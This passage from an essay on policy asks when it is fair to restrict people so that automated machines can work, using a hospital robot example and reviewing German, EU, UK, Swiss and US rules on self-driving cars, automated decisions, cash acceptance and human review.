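A rule amounts to a penalty or a ban for people who can't follow it. Four-year-olds and some people with dementia can't reliably use a crosswalk. A wheelchair user may have to travel in the road because the pavement has no ramp. A deaf pedestrian won't hear a robotaxi's loudspeaker, and a visitor may not own the transmitter that a city expects everyone to carry.

Exempting children from a rule against running into the road is fair, but it weakens the case for the rule. If a car must be able to cope with a child who runs out, it can usually cope with an adult who does. The operator can still argue that children run out only occasionally, and that traffic would stop if every adult did. That argument is about delay rather than safety, so the rule has to save enough time to justify the restriction.

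### Five questions

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any proposal to restrict people for a machine's sake.

1. Is the gain real? A promoter's forecast isn't enough, and neither is a faster machine if nobody is waiting for what it does.
2. Who receives it? Keeping to the right benefits everyone who has to do it, while a rule against crossing mid-block mostly benefits drivers.
3. Who bears the cost? This includes people who can't comply and people who lose the chance to object.
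4. Could the machine adapt instead? The answer depends on price as well as engineering, since almost any machine can adapt by slowing down.
5. Can the rule be undone? Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in 1967, but only after four years of preparation, and most rules are harder to reverse once people have built things around them.

If the gain isn't real, the proposal fails regardless of the answers to the other questions. Otherwise, a large gain can justify a burden on people who benefit from it or are compensated. The power to object matters most for the last question, because a government is unlikely to repeal a rule that nobody can complain about.

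In a fictional hospital, robots carry linen, waste, supplies and medicines. Visitors crowd the main corridor between two and four in the afternoon, and the robots keep stopping. The manager proposes closing the corridor to visitors during those hours and sending them by another route.

The robots make 100 trips in the two hours and lose six minutes on each, or ten hours in total. But 90 of the trips carry linen, waste and supplies that could go at another time. Only the ten medicine trips delay anything a patient needs, and they lose one hour in total, so the real gain is a tenth of what the manager's figures show.

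The hospital benefits most, because it can manage with fewer robots, and a few patients get their medicine sooner. But the detour takes each of the 600 visitors two more minutes, or 20 hours a day in total, and is hardest on those who find walking difficult. Confused patients may also wander into the corridor despite the signs, so the robots would still have to watch for people.

The hospital could adapt the machines' work fairly easily by moving the 90 trips to the morning or the night and having a porter carry the medicines. Even if each medicine delivery took the porter 12 minutes, that would take two hours a day, compared with 20 hours of visitors' time.

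A corridor closed only by a sign is easy to reopen. Reopening it would be much harder if the hospital then sold the spare robots, dismissed its porters and put beds along the quiet corridor. The manager should therefore leave the corridor open and change the robots' timetable.

The answer could change if the robots were carrying blood to an operating theatre 50 times a day and a six-minute delay could kill somebody. Reserving a strip of the corridor would then be reasonable, provided the hospital kept the rest open and staff helped anyone who couldn't stay out of it.

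## What can governments do to keep the duty to adapt on the machine?

In the hospital example, the manager could work out in an afternoon that the robots' timetable should change. But no law required anyone to do the calculation, and visitors had no formal way to object. Governments can give people a right to object. They can also require machines to cope with people as they are, or guarantee people a way to bypass the machine.

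### Principles from Germany and the EU

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry appointed a commission, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, to write ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Under Rule 17, systems "must adapt more to human communicative behaviour" instead of requiring people to become more adaptable. The rule mainly concerns cars that hand control back to a driver, who might be overloaded, so it would do little to help pedestrians.

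Rule 5 calls for cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, such as people walking or cycling. But it also lists confining the cars to controllable surroundings and building "intelligent" roads as ways to prevent dangerous situations. A city could therefore cite Rule 5 to justify fencing off a lane as easily as to justify slowing the cars down.

The commission was firmer about compulsion, holding that a general gain in safety alone can't justify making automation compulsory. Sparrow and Howard, by contrast, would ban human driving once cars drive more safely by themselves. In Rule 6, the commission objected to reducing a person to "a mere network element" and called it ethically questionable to make automated transport practically inescapable, which could happen even without a ban on human driving.

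In August 2017 the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. A 2021 law made some of them binding. When a crash is unavoidable, for example, a driverless car must put human life first and may not choose between people by age or sex. Rule 17 doesn't seem to have had a similar effect. The commission's 14 members included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and the president of Germany's largest motoring club, but nobody from a pedestrians' or cyclists' group.

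An EU expert group came closer to a general principle in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). Recommendation 5 is that cars should adapt to vulnerable road users instead of expecting those users to adapt. The report suggests comparing each type of road user's share of deaths with its share of the time people spend on the road. The table applies this comparison to an invented city where self-driving cars make their own passengers much safer.

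| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people in cars | 50 | 20 |
| Deaths of cyclists | 20 | 20 |
| Other road deaths | 30 | 30 |
| Cyclists' share of all deaths | 20% | 29% |
| Cyclists' share of time on the road | 4% | 4% |
| Ratio of the two shares | 5 | 7.1 |

Cyclists are no worse off than before, so the cars pass a basic test in Recommendation 1, that no group should face more risk from them than from ordinary cars. Under Recommendation 5, the city could still ask manufacturers to show how their cars reduce the danger to cyclists, for example by slowing down or leaving more space. The cars could also take extra care around young children, whose movements are harder to predict. Bonnefon and colleagues set two main conditions for this. The cars must reliably recognise young children, and the total harm to other groups must not rise above its present level.

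The report is only advice, and its Recommendation 4 partly works against keeping the duty to adapt on the machine. It suggests that governments consider changing traffic rules so that automated cars can drive safely without breaking them. Its example, a car mounting the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass, is harmless. But the recommendation isn't limited to rules for cars, so a government could use it to justify a new rule for pedestrians.

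### Britain's self-driving test

Britain has given its safety principles legal force through the Automated Vehicles Act. The Act became law on May 20, 2024, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Section 2, published as *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires ministers to state the principles they will use to decide whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car that fails the test is not authorised as self-driving.

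The Department for Transport published ten draft principles in its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*. Principle 5 reverses Andrew Ng's 2018 demand of pedestrians by requiring the cars to be predictable, which means behaving in ways that other road users understand and signalling their intentions clearly. Principle 7 requires them to be considerate around people at particular risk, including children and disabled people. Principle 8 requires them to respond safely to instructions from emergency services and other officials, which would cover the kind of mistake that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways.

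No car has taken the test yet. The consultation closed in September, and the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) says that ministers will put the principles before Parliament in 2027. Permits for automated passenger services are further along. In April, the transport minister Lightwood (2026) announced in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* that the regulations were going to Parliament.

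The draft is weaker on fairness than the government's earlier notes. The road safety group PACTS (2024) reported that those notes described a principle to ensure that automated vehicles do not adversely affect vulnerable road users. Under the draft, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". A manufacturer could argue that this permits a small increase in risk for pedestrians. The department says elsewhere in the consultation that no group's safety should suffer, but the draft principles do not include that statement.

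The test also assesses only the car. If a council fenced off a road so that a car could cope with it, the car would pass the test more easily. Under Principle 9, a car should operate only within the limits it was designed for, but the principle doesn't specify who may change a street to bring it within those limits.

Ministers must also report each year on how safely the cars are driving, but casualties can fall because fewer people dare to cross the road. Suppose people cross a road between junctions 2 million times a year and cars injure someone in one of every 200,000 crossings, or ten people a year. If fear of the traffic halves the number of crossings, only five people will be injured, though each crossing is as dangerous as before. Ministers could then credit the cars with halving injuries. The measure in Bonnefon and colleagues' report would partly correct this because it allows for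 time spent on the road, but ministers would also need to count how many people still cross.

### Punishing people who get in the way

A government could also shift the duty to adapt onto people by creating offences for obstructing automated vehicles. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, mostly decided against this in their 2022 joint report, *Automated vehicles*. They considered interference ranging from hacking to standing in front of a car, and found that most of it was already a crime.

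They therefore recommended only small changes. The offence of tampering with a vehicle should cover its sensors and software. The English offence of taking a vehicle without consent should cover vehicles with no driving seat, since a group who put an automated pizza delivery vehicle on top of a bus shelter might otherwise go unpunished. There should also be a more serious offence for dangerous interference that causes an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone.

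The commissions dropped the idea of making it an offence to tamper with the beacons and networks that the cars rely on, though 86% of respondents saw merit in it. Existing law already covered serious tampering, and they didn't want to criminalise splashing mud on a road sign.

Their restraint gives pedestrians only limited protection, because the existing offences are broad. In England it is a crime to wilfully obstruct the highway without a lawful excuse. In 2022 Parliament raised the maximum penalty from a fine to a prison sentence, mainly because of protesters who blocked roads. A pedestrian is very unlikely to be prosecuted for merely crossing in front of a robotaxi, but might be for doing it repeatedly for fun. Robotaxis also film their surroundings, so enforcement could become much stricter without any new law.

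The commissions' 2018 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, asked whether a car should ever be allowed to "edge through" a crowd, at the risk of hurting someone who didn't move. This is similar to the threat that Soni and Fox gave their vehicle. The 2026 draft principles don't settle the question, because a car that always creeps forward at the same speed is predictable but not very considerate.

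### The right to a human decision

People who deal with a benefits office or a lender need a different kind of protection. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives them the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

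Courts have enforced this. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score could count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. That year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of its app were automated, because its staff played little more than a symbolic role in them.

But a human can help only if the rules leave room for judgment. Under a fixed rule like the Danish example of 250 days, someone who had been in the country for 200 could ask for an official, who would count the days again and reach the same answer. Article 22 doesn't stop a parliament from removing discretion from the law beforehand.

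Governments have also begun to loosen the rule. Britain relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, though people can still ask for a human to review most significant decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception.

The EU's AI Act regulates both AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, to let the person overseeing them disregard or reverse their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 1% target reported in the nH Predict case would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

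Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, while digital rights groups opposed the change as a retreat. Because of the delay, nobody knows yet how well the duties work. They largely exclude cars and aircraft, which the EU regulates through separate approval rules.

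### Living offline and paying cash

In June 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life. The canton of Neuchâtel adopted a similar right the following year. This is the broadest protection of its kind, but it doesn't specify which public offices must keep a counter open, and it gives people little recourse against a private bank that closes its branches. Courts or legislators will have to work out what it requires.

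Laws that require shops to take cash are much narrower and easier to enforce. Massachusetts has had one since 1978. New Jersey, Philadelphia and San Francisco passed theirs in 2019, and New York City followed in 2020. Supporters wanted to protect customers without bank accounts. Retailers objected, correctly, that cash costs money to count and guard and attracts robbers, but shops had long accepted those costs.

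Amazon's Go shops were a test of how these laws would affect an automated system. Customers scanned an app at the entrance, cameras and sensors recorded what they took, and Amazon charged their accounts. The system worked only for people with a smartphone and a payment card. Amazon warned Philadelphia that a cash law could stop it from opening a shop there. In May 2019, as pressure grew in several cities, it opened a shop in New York where staff accepted cash. Accepting cash made the automated shop somewhat less convenient, but it still worked.

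Norway strengthened the right to pay cash in October 2024, but exempted vending machines and shops with no staff. The exemption is practical, since somebody has to collect the money, but it also lets a shop escape the duty to accept cash by automating completely, which gives retailers a small extra reason to do so.

### Decisions reserved for doctors

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, protects professional judgement in health insurance. Insurers may use software when they review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the relevant area may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. The software must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and regulators can inspect it. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill.

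SB 1120 mostly avoids the usual objection to such laws, that they slow down approvals, because software can still approve a request without a doctor. Human judgement is required only for decisions that go against the patient. Legislators could copy this for benefits or loans, though approving a bad application would then take less work than refusing it.

The weakness of SB 1120 is that a doctor can sign a refusal without really considering it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 requests would take 100 hours in total, while at five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours, or about 80 doctors working full time for the two months. SB 1120 sets no minimum time, so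 its effect depends on regulators asking how the doctors reached their decisions.

SB 1120 wouldn't have protected the patients in the nH Predict case, because federal rules govern Medicare Advantage. It also doesn't generally cover employers that pay their staff's medical bills directly.

### Making new restrictions harder to slip in

None of these measures would stop a council or agency from quietly restricting people to accommodate a machine, but some further proposals would make that harder.

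Governments could require companies to publish what their machines assume about people. Germany's ethics commission wanted the guidance for programming automated cars to be public and independently reviewed. Britain has gone part of the way with the 2024 Act, which made it an offence to withhold safety information from regulators or mislead them, as the Law Commissions had proposed. About two-thirds of the 73 people and organisations that responded had agreed with the proposals, but the self-driving software firm Oxbotica had called criminal sanctions "not practicable". But the information goes to regulators, so a pedestrian would still not know how fast a robotaxi assumes a bystander might step into the road.

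Companies would probably object that rivals could copy the figures and pranksters could exploit them. A more serious difficulty is that software may not contain any such figure if it learns to drive from examples. A regulator could still test the cars by sending a dummy out from behind a parked van at several speeds, as the American braking standard does in one of its scenarios, and publish the results.

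Governments could also be required to assess each new restriction before introducing it. Tennant and colleagues want regulators to say early on what public interests the rules of the road should serve, and not to commit to a single technology. An agency could publish a page or two explaining what the machine can't do, who would benefit from the restriction and why the machine can't adapt instead. Danish ministries already explain why a bill departs from the principles for digital-ready law, so they could also explain why a bill removes an official's judgement.

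The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on people's rights before using them. The assessment covers the system itself, but not a by-law that clears people out of its way. Officials may also treat the assessment as a form to fill in after they have decided, or give "safety" as the only reason for a fence. Both would be harder if officials were asked whether the fence would still be necessary with a better machine.

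If restrictions had expiry dates, whoever wanted to keep one would have to justify it. English councils can already try out a traffic restriction under an experimental order, which lasts at most 18 months. People can object during the first six months, after seeing its effects. Operators could reasonably argue that a shuttle lane isn't worth building for 18 months. A restriction that requires construction could therefore run for longer, perhaps ten years, and then lapse unless the operator showed that current machines still needed it.

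Renewal can easily become routine, but expiry dates can have real effects. Texas has reviewed its state agencies on a fixed schedule since the 1970s and has abolished dozens of them. However, Texas has permanent staff to do the reviews, which a small town with one fenced-off street would not have.

The remaining proposal is to make those who benefit from a rule pay for what it costs others. For example, if an AI agent's operator had to pay for people's time, it would have no reason to want a rule that cost them more than it saved the operator. Commenters made a similar argument to the FAA about Part 108, saying that drone operators should bear more of the cost of sharing the sky.

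The United States has done this with radio frequencies. In the 1990s mobile phone companies wanted frequencies that railways, power companies and others were using for microwave links. The Federal Communications Commission made the newcomers pay to move the existing users to equipment that worked as well as their old equipment. To stop those users from holding out for more money, it limited the time for voluntary negotiations. After that, the newcomers could require them to move, on fair terms.

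Compensation would suit pilots' beacons, because the cost is mostly the price of a device. It works less well when the loss isn't financial. For instance, paying a person with dementia would not help them follow a crossing rule.

### The cost of delay

The most serious objection to requirements like these is that they delay machines that would save lives. Britain's Department for Transport used this argument when it decided against a standard higher than careful and competent driving. It said that requirements beyond the international rules would slow authorisation and so postpone the safety benefits. Companies added that nobody had defined a higher standard that regulators could measure. One respondent warned that very cautious cars might provoke human drivers into driving aggressively. Other respondents thought the chosen standard was too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk.

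The number of deaths caused by a delay depends on how long it lasts and how much driving the cars would do. About 1,600 people a year die on British roads. If automated cars did 1% of the driving and cut deaths on those journeys by 80%, a year's delay would lead to about 13 more deaths and a month's delay to about one. If they did half the driving, a year's delay would lead to 640 more deaths. This is a strong argument against a rule that would keep good cars off the road for years, but not against a disclosure requirement that takes a few weeks, where it is weak.

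The argument also applies mainly to requirements for the machine. An expiry date on a rule for pedestrians doesn't delay the approval of any car, and a car that can drive on ordinary streets doesn't need the rule. The argument is stronger where a machine can't run safely without a restriction. For example, making a driverless metro wait years for permission to install platform doors would be a loss.

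### Objecting in time

In July 2023 train companies in England proposed closing most of the country's ticket offices and moving staff onto platforms and concourses. The companies pointed out that passengers bought only about 12% of tickets at the counter. Their agreement with the government required them to consult the public and two passenger watchdogs. The watchdogs received about 750,000 responses and objected to the plans. On October 31 the government asked the companies to withdraw them.

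This was mainly a dispute about costs, but the closures would have made many passengers rely on machines and apps that couldn't handle unusual journeys or people who needed help. Passengers could object through an existing procedure while the offices were still open. Without the watchdogs' approval, the companies would have had to take each closure to the transport secretary.

Spanish bank customers won a smaller victory without any such procedure. In early 2022 Carlos San Juan, a 78-year-old retired doctor from Valencia, collected more than 600,000 signatures under the slogan "I'm old, not an idiot". He wanted banks to stop pushing older people towards apps and cash machines. In February the banks voluntarily promised longer counter hours and priority for older customers, but this couldn't bring back the thousands of branches that had already closed.

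The pilots who commented on Part 108 objected while the rule could still be changed. The repeal of jaywalking laws came too late to give American pedestrians back the old street, because cities had spent decades rebuilding their roads around fast traffic. In Denmark, too few people preferred paper letters for the national postal service to keep delivering them.
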